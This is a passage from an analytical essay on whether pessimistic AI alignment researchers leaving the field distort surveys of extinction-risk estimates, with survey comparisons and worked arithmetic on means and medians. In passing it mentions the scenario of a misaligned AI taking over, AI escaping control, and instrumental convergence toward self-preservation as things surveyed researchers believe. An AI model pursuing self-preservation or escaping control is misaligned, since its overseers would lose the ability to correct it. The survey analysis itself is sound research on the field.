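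The commenter's figure prompted a reply from a climate activist in the group Scientist Rebellion, who thought alignment researchers could learn from how the group had handled a similar problem. Members had become too depressed to act, and the group came to see this as a main threat to its work. It introduced training and asked members which activities drained them and which they could keep up for another decade. The activist reported that this was working and that people didn't need to be optimistic to keep going. This is one member's impression, and research may be different, because a theorist may have nothing to show for a year of work, whereas a protester can at least see that a march took place.

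Burnout also isn't a reliable sign of pessimism. Abram Demski was somewhat burned out when he left MIRI, but he blamed years of secret research and went on working on alignment. A researcher can be exhausted or content whatever she expects the outcome to be. If she leaves after a bad year, a colleague who knows only that she was tired and worried about AI can't tell which made her leave, and she may not be sure herself.

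### People who stopped

Almost no alignment researchers seem to have published a first-person account of deciding the work was futile and then doing nothing more about AI. Yudkowsky's remarks about trying less hard are the closest well-known example, but he went on to campaign. Some readers of his post described a kind of resignation. One shared Yudkowsky's pessimism, had no ideas he thought would survive Yudkowsky's scrutiny, and said he would only cultivate his garden. But he had never worked on alignment, so he hadn't left the field.

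Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards research team in February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he hoped to explore a poetry degree, wanted to write and do more facilitation and coaching, and did not know what would come next. News coverage made his departure look like a clear case of giving up. Elliott's report for the British broadcaster LBC was more definite than Sharma had been, describing an AI safety boss who had quit to write poetry and was taking a degree in it.

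Mrinank Sharma's reasons for leaving Anthropic were broader than AI. Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes him as saying that he had achieved what he wanted at the company. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, for himself, the company and society at large. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, not just from AI or bioweapons.

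Sharma doesn't say in any of this that alignment research can't succeed. He listed his work with some satisfaction, including research on why models flatter their users and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also thinks that poetic and scientific truth both have something essential to contribute to the development of new technology, which suggests he doesn't consider the whole effort futile. He has left technical work, at least for now, but by his own account he hasn't made a pessimistic exit or withdrawn in the sense used here.

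Sharma's departure does show how a person can drop out of view. In a separate post he said he would move back to the United Kingdom and become "invisible for a period of time". A survey organiser who took him at his word would not invite him to take part.

### Why withdrawal is undercounted

Even announced departures vary greatly in how many people hear of them. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's widely read post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, over what he saw as the neglect of safety, drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew roughly 1 million in its first two days. There is no comparable count for researchers who tell only a manager and a few friends that they are leaving.

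Researchers who leave because they think nothing will help have little reason to announce it, and may not want to discourage former colleagues. People who publish warnings usually hope to change something, and are still working on AI risk while they write them. The next job of someone who has given up, perhaps in ordinary software, looks like any other career change. She may also have left gradually, first taking on less work, then taking a break and not returning, so that even she couldn't name the month she left.

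Suppose ten researchers leave because they think alignment is nearly hopeless. Five become campaigners and five withdraw. All the campaigners give interviews, and one of the others writes a farewell post. Anyone compiling a list from public sources would find six pessimists and conclude that pessimists who leave nearly always campaign, when half withdrew.

Surveys lose more when researchers withdraw entirely than when they become campaigners. Yudkowsky and Soares stopped doing technical research, but their views are public and a survey organiser can easily contact them through their employer. Someone who has withdrawn may not be listed with any organisation, and her old work address has probably stopped working. If an invitation does reach her, it asks her to estimate the chance of human extinction, which she may have left the field to think about less, and she has every right to ignore it.

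Campaigners' answers may not be a good substitute for those of the people who withdrew. By the earlier arithmetic, people with the least hope have the strongest reason to withdraw, so those who did would be more pessimistic than the campaigners. But exhaustion can also stop someone who puts p(doom) at 40%, and a researcher who thinks survival very unlikely may keep going for years, as Soares did. A survey organiser could get a rough count by asking former colleagues how many people they know who withdrew. The colleagues' reports of what those people believed would be much less reliable, because someone who left quietly may never have told them.

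## Who is reached by surveys of AI safety researchers

The argument that departures cancel the field's upward bias assumes that this bias exists and that people who leave drop out of surveys. The second assumption has some support, because someone who has withdrawn from AI safety is hard to find and has little reason to answer a survey about it. But surveys choose whom to ask in very different ways, and some organisers would not have reached MIRI's researchers even before they left.

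### Worried people who join, and people who join and become worried

Someone who thinks AI has a one in three chance of causing a disaster has a much stronger reason to take a job trying to prevent it than someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. In an online discussion of why researchers disagree about AI risk, one participant said that people commonly enter the field by reading MIRI's writing, which tends to leave them with a high p(doom), and then competing for a limited number of safety jobs. The participant added that this was what Yudkowsky and his colleagues had wanted.

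Even outside the profession, people interested in AI risk seem to give high estimates of it. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and its estimates were far higher than those of AI authors, though the wording of the question also differed.

Departures could add to this effect. A researcher whose p(doom) was 30% when she joined and is now 2% may go back to ordinary programming, and surveys of safety researchers would then no longer include her low estimate. But she may also stay because she likes the work and is good at it.

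In an argument on a forum, a full-time alignment researcher claimed that people become more pessimistic the longer they think about the problem. The researcher had started out as an optimist and become more pessimistic, and thought that people with low estimates of the risk rarely engage with the strongest arguments. The researcher admitted having no study to cite.

The other, a sceptic, replied that nobody should have to defer to people just because they have read tens of thousands of words of arguments for doom. The sceptic added that if the most pessimistic people do enter the field, and few of them leave after becoming less pessimistic, they would bet that something extremely similar is true of biological risk, climate change and the long-term welfare of animals. They were slightly less confident that it is true of national defence and global health.

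The bet is about whether AI safety is unusual. If people who work on any danger tend to think it is a big one, an outsider can't learn much about AI from knowing that AI safety researchers are worried. An offer to bet shows only that the sceptic was confident, but the guess seems reasonable. It also matters for the question of who leaves. If people who become less worried mostly stay, their lower estimates remain in the average, which then has less upward bias for departing pessimists to cancel.

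AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey of 2,778 AI authors described earlier, gives some evidence in the *FAQ* about its surveys on whether thinking about AI risk raises people's estimates. In 2023 it asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had discussed the subject a few times at most gave a median of 5% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

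The authors who had thought most about the subject did not come much closer to the estimates common among safety researchers. The median at a 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders, discussed below, was 25%. This suggests that much of the gap comes from who becomes a safety researcher. But a person can think about AI's social impacts for years without studying the arguments about alignment. Field found that 63% of AI experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers rely heavily on this claim.

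Both explanations are probably partly true, and who joins the field seems to matter more than what people learn in it. None of these surveys followed people from before they entered the field, so the relative weight of the two is a guess.

Pay and status could also push risk estimates up after people join. One forum participant argued that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend entirely on the risk being high. Another replied that AI developers profit from playing the risk down, so the same kind of argument works in either direction. A third thought job security was a poor explanation because people with these skills can easily find other work, but said status might matter.

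### No comparison group is neutral

One way to measure the upward bias is to compare safety researchers with people who have no stake in the subject, such as forecasters with good records on other questions. These forecasters tend to give much lower estimates of AI risk. But someone in the same discussion pointed out that selection could affect both groups. Forecasters who became worried about AI may have left to work on AI safety, which would lower the average estimate among the remaining forecasters and widen the gap between the groups, even if nobody's estimate changed after the move.

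This could explain much of the gap only if many forecasters had moved. The objection is sound in principle, but nobody in the exchange knew of any figures on how many had. A forecaster who changes jobs also keeps her record, so an organiser who invites people for their past accuracy could still include her, though perhaps on the list of AI experts instead.

The same thing can happen to AI researchers in general. Another forum participant warned that the safety community, by urging worried people to stay out of ordinary AI research, would leave the field to people who agreed there was no problem. Coxon's resignation, for example, took a very worried researcher off the staff who make models more capable. Subtracting AI researchers' average from safety researchers' average would therefore exaggerate the bias, because worried people who move from one group to the other lower the average of the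 group they leave.

Expert surveys may also include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower estimates of the risk, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful soon may therefore fear it more.

### Sampling frames and non-response

Suppose two alignment researchers resign in January 2024 because they think the research is nearly hopeless. One starts campaigning for a halt to AI development. The other becomes a school mathematics teacher and stops following AI. Each published their last paper in 2023. Whether a survey reaches them depends first on its sampling frame, meaning the people its organisers invite.

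A survey that invites only current technical staff misses researchers as soon as they resign. If the organisers instead invite anyone who has done a lot of alignment research, people who leave stay eligible. MIRI's Rob Bensinger used a similar rule for his 2021 survey, in which respondents could tick a box to say that they were doing or had done technical safety research. Organisers who use such a rule still have to find the people who have left, such as a former researcher who now teaches.

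A third option is to invite people who have recently published conference papers. Both leavers would stay on such a list for about a year. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2023, so it could have invited the teacher almost a year after she left. A survey a year later, using 2024 papers, would miss her, and it would also miss the campaigner unless he had kept publishing.

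Organisers can also post an open call on a forum where alignment researchers write. The campaigner probably still reads the forum because he wants to persuade the people there, but the teacher doesn't, so the survey would include only the more visible kind of leaver.

Non-response, when people are invited to a survey but don't answer, biases the results if their opinions differ from those of the people who do. A reader can usually judge the sampling frame from the survey's description, but this bias is harder to check because the organisers often know little about the people who didn't reply.

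Pessimists who leave technical work might have been missing from a survey even if they had stayed. The organisers might never have included people like them, or the pessimists might have ignored the invitation, as many current researchers do. Their leaving can lower the survey's estimates of risk only if they would otherwise have answered it.

### Surveys of the safety community

Surveys since 2022 have used most of these frames. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR AI published in 2024, reports on interviews. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, also from 2024, covers one questionnaire for alignment researchers and another for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The table also includes Field's survey, the three most recent AI Impacts surveys, and a poll of guests at the Summit on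 Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival.

| Survey | Answers collected | People invited | Responses | Would a MIRI researcher turned campaigner have been asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Authors at two 2021 conferences | 738 of about 4,270 | Unlikely |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 of about 20,000 | Unlikely |
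| *Big Picture AI Safety* | March 2023 to February 2024 | Safety experts with varied views and backgrounds | 17 interviews | Yes, but nobody from MIRI was available |
| AE Studio | 2024 | Alignment researchers who read two forums | About 125 | Could have seen the call, but probably not eligible |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 2,052 of 19,874 | Unlikely |
| Field | By 2025 | Mostly conference authors, plus fellows of a safety programme | 111 of 1,090 | No |
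| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Guests at the meeting | 59 agreed to publication | Only as a guest |

The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* looked for people with different opinions, backgrounds and levels of seniority, but also for people who were easy to track down. The interviews covered what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe and how likely that was, what would reduce the risk, and what mistakes the safety community had made. Seven of the 17 people interviewed accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight didn't necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every interview.

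The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. This was a problem because many of the 17 interviewees criticised MIRI, and nobody from MIRI was there to respond. The mistakes interviewees mentioned included relying too much on theoretical arguments, putting people off with extreme views, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause in AI development. Most of these complaints could apply to MIRI or to positions it shares.

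MIRI was absent from the interviews because of non-response. The interviewer included MIRI in the sampling frame, and leaving technical work had not made its researchers ineligible. The first interviews also took place before MIRI announced its change of strategy, so the people the interviewer approached may still have been doing research. The project might have missed them even if MIRI had never changed course.

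There were so few interviews that one or two more pessimists would have noticeably changed the picture of the field. The interviewer warned readers to take the results lightly and noted that everyone interviewed was at least somewhat convinced that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Readers would have had to look elsewhere for MIRI's views, which are easy to find because its leaders publish so much.

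AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It promised to donate $40 for each eligible response, which might appeal more to people who still care about AI safety than to those who have lost interest in it. The alignment researchers who responded generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the plausible approaches well. About two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Even so, most didn't expect AGI within five years.

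Chughtai used almost the same words about alignment when he warned about AI after leaving Google DeepMind. Respondents to AE Studio's survey agreed with him and were still doing research, which is more evidence that believing the work is behind schedule doesn't usually make people quit. To distinguish potential leavers from the rest, a survey would need a question about whether the research is nearly hopeless.

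About 60% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed had been in the field for less than two years, and most were under 30. Yudkowsky and Soares had given up research before most of these people arrived. The two could easily have seen the call for participants on LessWrong, but the survey was for technical alignment researchers, so they would have had to still consider themselves researchers. AE Studio's other survey was for effective altruists not involved in technical alignment, so a campaigner who belonged to that community would fit it better.

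AE Studio's list of respondents' employers includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and FAR AI, but not MIRI. The list covers only people who chose to name their organisation, so a MIRI researcher may have answered without naming MIRI. MIRI employed its agent foundations group until the middle of 2024, and the group's members would have been eligible.

The respondents ranked theoretical approaches well below testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and studying their internal calculations. If MIRI's theorists didn't answer, the survey may have understated support for theory. But MIRI's leaders had themselves lost faith in the agent foundations group's work, so including MIRI's answers wouldn't necessarily have raised theory's ranking.

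Field surveyed roughly ten safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, so their answers can't tell us much about safety researchers in general. Most of them wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", and they were much more inclined than academics and industry staff to think that AI could escape control. Most of the other people Field invited had published at NeurIPS. Although Field took the survey's definition of AGI from MIRI's Rob Bensinger, someone who had left MIRI to campaign would have been invited only by chance, for instance as a co-author of a NeurIPS paper.

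### The 2026 poll of safety leaders

The most recent of these surveys is the hardest to classify. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, but the full range was 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 respondents put the risk at 70% or higher.

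The organisers acknowledged that these people had probably already decided the risks deserved their attention. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and said it wouldn't necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

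Not all the guests were technical researchers, so someone who had left research for advocacy could have been invited. Leaving might even have improved her chances if she now ran an organisation. Someone who had left the field altogether would have had almost no chance, because the meeting was for leaders and key thinkers.

The event's guest list isn't public. One commenter thought the organisers had strongly favoured a cluster of views that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another listed groups that this cluster didn't represent well, including people close to MIRI and supporters of a pause. The second commenter didn't know whether the organisers had invited the leading critics from each group, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI's, and suggested checking. An organiser replied that an event about existential risk could fairly select for people who shared that concern.

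The organisers did not exclude very pessimistic people, since nine respondents gave high estimates. It is unknown whether any of the nine came from MIRI or had stopped doing research. The poll could overstate, understate or roughly match p(doom) among people who think about AI risk, depending on whom the organisers left out.

The poll also asked respondents to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14 options, chosen by 15%. Some respondents may have ranked it low because it already had more money than the others. But someone who moved from alignment research to advocacy in 2026 would have been following fairly ordinary advice from the field's leaders, so her move would be weak evidence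 that she had lost hope in research.

### Surveys of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts sends its surveys to people who have recently published at the leading machine-learning venues. Some of them work on safety, but the surveys don't target safety researchers. In 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it expanded to six venues, which brought in many more people who weren't familiar with its surveys.

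AI Impacts was unlikely to invite a MIRI researcher in any of these years, because MIRI kept most of its results secret from 2017 and the main machine-learning conferences seldom publish theory like agent foundations. AI Impacts would probably not have invited Yudkowsky and Soares even if they had stayed in research, so their leaving is not why its results lack the views of MIRI's most pessimistic people.

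Staff of an AI company who publish regularly may still be surveyed after they leave. If Chughtai had a paper at one of the six venues in 2025, a survey at the end of 2026 could reach him even though he no longer does alignment research. But AI Impacts can write only to people whose contact details it finds, and a paper may list a work email address that stopped working when its author resigned.

Current staff of the leading companies are also scarce in these samples. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers think the survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Many alignment researchers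 work at these companies, so they can be missing from the sampling frame without having changed jobs.

Concern rose modestly over the three survey rounds. In 2022 the median author surveyed put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Grace (2023), who leads the surveys, calculated that the share of respondents who put it at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% on three of the four questions about such outcomes and 10% on the other.

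The median for the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 51% in December 2024, according to Portfolio. In 2023 it ranged from 38% to 51% across AI Impacts' questions about such outcomes.

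Even this rise doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more worried. Each survey uses a new list of authors, and the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, so the two samples may have differed in who published and who chose to answer, which could have raised or lowered the estimates.

Two other surveys of AI researchers are less useful for comparison because neither was a survey of safety researchers. In one, with more than 4,000 respondents, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question, but Portfolio points out that a person can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about everyday ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll from October 2026 in which 30.4% of AI authors found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within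 five years.

### Who ignores the invitation

Most of the people AI Impacts writes to don't answer, so its surveys might over-represent researchers who already fear AI and under-represent those who find the subject silly. To limit this, its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it usually paid respondents $50 so that people who didn't care about the topic would also have a reason to take part. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction.

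Safety researchers probably answer more readily than others. AI Impacts says a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Nearly all safety researchers should be in this group, so they were probably at most about a tenth of the sample. The median was also the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject, who are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI.

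In 2022 Grace also sent invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and the response rates were about the same. She warned that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, but if MIRI's name strongly attracted worried researchers, the effect would probably have shown up.

These checks are better at detecting too many worried people than too few sceptics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect AI to cause doom, and that some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build machines better than people at every task. AI Impacts' check on people who had not thought about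 the subject can't show how many others like Dietterich, who clearly had, refused.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to take its survey. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve replies from thousands of people who didn't respond are too few to estimate how common that view is. A few more sceptics like Dietterich would lower the mean slightly, but moving a median of 5% or 10% would take many more.

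Some people don't answer for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the people who answer tend to be those with less email, such as junior researchers, and those keen to make their opinions known. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

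If Mitchell is right, the former researchers most likely to answer a survey are the campaigners, because they want people to know their opinions. So a survey could invite every past alignment researcher and still get answers from nearly all the campaigners and almost none of the people who withdrew.

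## How far the leavers could move the average

The argument's fourth premise is that the leavers are numerous and extreme enough to cancel the effect of who joined. It is the easiest of the four to test because the test is simple arithmetic and rough figures exist for most of the inputs. In a field of 600 people, losing a dozen pessimists changes the average risk estimate by about one percentage point.

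### What an offset is

Suppose well-informed people who weren't drawn to the field by worry would put p(doom) at 20% on average, while everyone who has ever done alignment research averages 30%, a bias of 10 points. If the most pessimistic researchers leave and those who remain average 28%, the departures offset 2 of the 10 points.

The 20% figure is an assumption. Nobody has surveyed well-informed people whose interest in AI risk had nothing to do with how worried they were, and such a group would probably be hard to find. Any claim that departures have cancelled the bias therefore depends on a guess about its size.

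For readers who want the opinion of everyone who has done the research, the right answer in the example is 30%, and nothing offsets the error caused by the missing leavers.

The statistic matters too. Departures can cancel the bias in the mean and leave the median badly wrong.

### The effect on the mean

Let f be the leavers' share of all stayers and leavers together. Adding the leavers' answers back raises the mean by

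f × (leavers' mean − stayers' mean).

If 600 stayers average 30% and 12 leavers average 90%, the leavers are about 2% of the combined group and the two averages are 60 points apart, so adding the leavers back raises the mean by about 1.2 points. Both the number of leavers and their average are high estimates. Fewer than ten named people clearly or possibly left because they had lost hope in research, and the five MIRI researchers who answered a survey in 2021 averaged 80%.

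To hide an upward bias of 10 points, f would have to be 10/60, or one sixth, which means 120 leavers beside the 600 stayers. Even if every leaver were certain of disaster, it would take 100 leavers. The whole technical field had only about 300 people in 2022, so a loss that large would have been hard to overlook.

The table shows how many percentage points the mean rises for other numbers of leavers and other degrees of pessimism. The 600 stayers average 30% in every case.

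| Leavers | Leavers average 60% | Leavers average 80% | Leavers average 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 120 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

People who withdraw quietly are easy to miss, so there are probably more leavers than known names. Suppose there are ten known cases, and four people withdrew unnoticed for each of them. If those 50 leavers put the chance of disaster at 90% on average, their absence would lower the survey's mean by 4.6 points. That would be a serious error, but it would take many unnoticed leavers, all nearly certain of disaster, to produce even half of a 10-point bias.

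Whether any one person counts as a leaver matters much less. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Coxon moved from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, but Mint reported that he had only considered a safety role. If the Free Press Journal is right, he was briefly a safety researcher and might count as a leaver. He has not given his own estimate of the risk, but even an answer of 90% would change the mean of 600 answers by only a tenth of a percentage point.

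If the leavers would have replied to the survey half as often as the stayers, their leaving has roughly half the effect on the average. Most surveys of the field are also small. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean of 44 answers has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the loss of a dozen people from the field wouldn't be detectable in a survey that size.

### Leavers who weren't pessimists

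The formula uses the average p(doom) of everyone who left, including those who weren't pessimists. The earlier example of departure rates had 600 researchers, 60 of whom thought the research nearly hopeless. If those 60 put p(doom) at 90% and the other 540 put it at 20%, the mean is 27%. If 12 of the pessimists and 54 of the others then leave, the pessimists are leaving at twice the rate. The 66 leavers average about 33%, and the mean of the remaining 534 is 26.3%.

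Doubling the departure rate among pessimists lowers the mean by 0.7 points. If they left at that doubled rate five times in a row and nobody joined, the mean would still be about 24%. Pessimists have to leave much faster than everyone else, or keep leaving faster for a long time, before the effect shows up in a survey.

Optimists who leave raise the average of those who remain, but nobody has counted them. If 12 people who put the risk at 90% leave a field whose remaining members average 30%, the departure of 29 people at 5% is enough to cancel the effect, because the pessimists' estimates total 720 points above that average (12 × 60) and the optimists' total 725 points below it (29 × 25).

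Public statements probably exaggerate how much leavers and stayers differ on AI risk. In October 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with current and former AI company employees about extinction risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, notes that such interviews come mostly from former employees, because companies discourage current ones from talking, mainly through cultural pressure. If worried stayers keep quiet, comparing published estimates will make stayers look less worried than they are. An anonymous survey should reduce this problem.

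### The median and the spread

The median depends on how many leavers there are and hardly at all on how extreme their answers are. If every leaver's answer is above the new median, it makes no difference whether they say 60% or 99%. The half of the restored group below the new median then consists entirely of stayers, so the new median is the stayers' 0.5/(1 − f) quantile, where f is the leavers' share of the restored group.

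If the leavers would all have answered above the new median, adding 12 of them to 600 stayers moves the median to the 51st percentile of the stayers' answers, and adding 120 moves it to the 60th. The size of that shift in percentage points depends on how the stayers' answers are spread. In the February 2026 poll of safety leaders, the median was 25% and a quarter of the answers lay between 25% and 50%. If these had been evenly spaced, the 51st percentile would be 26% and the 60th would be 35%. But people prefer round numbers, and if everyone from the 45th percentile to the 65th had said 25%, adding 120 pessimists wouldn't move the median.

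Selection works differently, because it can keep out large numbers of people with low estimates, which moves the median a long way. In a hypothetical reference group, 60% of people say 5%, 30% say 30% and 10% say 90%, so the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. In a hypothetical group of 25 alignment researchers, everyone who would say 90% has left, and of those who remain, 9 say 5% and 16 say 30%. Their mean is also 21%, because the departures exactly offset the selection, but their median is 30%, six times that of the reference group.

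Opinions also vary more within the reference group, where the standard deviation is about 26 points, than among the researchers, where it is 12. One in ten people in the reference group is nearly sure of disaster, but none of the surveyed researchers are. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the mean, but each removes people from one end of the range, so together they make the field look more united than it would without them. Anyone who reads a survey to find out whether a respectable minority expects the worst will get the wrong answer.

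A survey that loses its most extreme respondents may also lose some of its most useful replies. In Bensinger's 2021 survey of the field, one respondent answered 98% and 96% to the two questions, and another answered about 2% to both. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates had left many more substantive comments than the others, but he didn't know why.

A few leavers could have a big effect on an average of log odds, which some people use to combine forecasts. This method gives great weight to answers near 0% or 100%. Suppose the stayers' log odds average out to 30%. Losing 36 people who would each say 99.9% would make this average 10 points too low, whereas it would take about 100 such people to do the same to an average of probabilities. The surveys described here report means and medians, which is perhaps wise. A single answer of 100% makes the average log odds infinite, and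 nobody can tell 99.9% from 99.99% well enough to justify giving the difference so much weight.

### What removing MIRI does to a real survey

The best available data for testing this are old. In May 2021, before GPT-4 was released and before MIRI's leaders turned to campaigning, Bensinger reported on two questions he had sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021). He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared the survey at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Forty-four people answered.

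The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Both questions are somewhat broader than p(doom) as most surveys define it, since they could also count a future in which people survive but flourish much less than they might have. The mean answer was about 30% on the first question and 40% on the second.

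One person gave only ranges. The other 43 answers to the second question, which Bensinger later broke down by employer, look like this:

| Respondents | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Other stated affiliations | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| No affiliation stated | 16 | 45% | 35% |
| All | 43 | 40% | 30% |

Without the five people from MIRI, the mean falls to 35%. The formula gives the same drop of about 5 points, since f is 5/43 and MIRI's mean is 45 points above everyone else's. The remaining 38 people come from two groups with medians of 26% and 35%, so their combined median must lie between those figures. Removing five high answers can't have raised the median above the original 30%, so it fell by at most about 4 points.

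This is about as far as losing MIRI could move any survey of the field. MIRI supplied an eighth of the answers, a far larger share than it could today, and the calculation removes all five of its respondents, although several MIRI researchers continued alignment research elsewhere. Seventeen people at MIRI received the survey. If all of them had since left and their answers averaged 80%, adding them to 600 stayers who averaged 30% would raise the mean by 1.4 points.

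Some of the 16 people who gave no affiliation may have worked at MIRI, which would make MIRI's true effect on the 2021 mean larger. The 16 were more pessimistic than the people who named an employer other than MIRI. Bensinger also worried that his job at MIRI had made his colleagues more likely to respond. MIRI made up 15% of the people he invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so any such effect was small.

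He also found that his colleagues in other organisations were less worried than he had thought. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent and drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. Among the 2021 respondents from these organisations who did technical or strategy research, 11 of 19 gave more than 10% on the first question. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017, but also doubted that his original claim had been right. Pessimists leaving could be one of those changes, though the field's growth is a simpler explanation.

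### A similar survey with a much lower result

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had surveyed many of the same organisations in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They mainly wanted to know which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers found most likely, but they also asked for the overall probability. The mean was 23% and the median was 10%, compared with 40% and 30% in Bensinger's survey.

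| | Bensinger | Carlier, Clarke and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | May 2021 | August 2020 |
| Responses | 44 of about 117 | 75 of 135 |
| MIRI's share of stated affiliations | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Outcome | Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | Any existential catastrophe due to AI |
| Form of answer | Any number | Choice from a list |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |
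| Median | 30% | 10% |

MIRI's near absence from the second survey explains only part of the difference in means. Removing MIRI from both surveys leaves means of about 35% and 22%, so 13 of the 17 points remain. To explain the whole difference, about 32 people who thought like MIRI's respondents would have to be missing from the 2020 answers, nearly twice as many as the 17 people at MIRI whom Bensinger invited.

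The wording should have pushed the results the other way, because the same person should give a higher answer to a question that covers more outcomes. Carlier and his colleagues counted catastrophes from misuse of AI and from wars that AI made worse, and even cases where humanity loses out by using too little AI. When a reader objected to putting too much and too little AI use in one question, one of the organisers defended the choice but said they should have explained it in the instructions. One organiser suggested that some respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition, and that Bensinger's phrase about the future's value sounds more likely.

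Bensinger thought the list of answers mattered. It offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which made low answers seem normal. The low options also came first, so respondents had to scroll a long way to reach the high ones, but he doubted that the order had much effect.

He also pointed to differences in who took part. He had invited OpenAI, people who had recently left it, and DeepMind, though no respondent listed DeepMind as their affiliation. The 2020 survey left out all three and included many smaller groups and independent researchers, several of whom didn't focus mainly on advanced AI. His survey was much shorter, so it may have attracted busier people or people less interested in the subject. He had also run it just after an online argument in which he defended high estimates of AI risk, so respondents who had followed the argument could have shifted their answers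 towards his.

Even with MIRI set aside, he had expected the choice of groups to make a large difference, because he suspected that organisations disagree widely. His results support this, with OpenAI respondents giving a mean of 21% on the question where MIRI's gave 80%. An organiser who invites one organisation and forgets another can easily change a small survey's average by more than the departure of every known pessimist would.

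### The gap with machine-learning researchers

Subtracting machine-learning researchers' estimates from safety researchers' is an unreliable way to estimate the upward bias, if only because the result depends on the choice of safety survey. The mean in the 2023 survey of machine-learning authors was 16%, 7 points below Carlier's figure and 24 points below Bensinger's. If 600 stayers averaged 30% and the leavers averaged 90%, the absence of about 80 leavers would offset a bias of 7 points, and the absence of 400 would offset one of 24.

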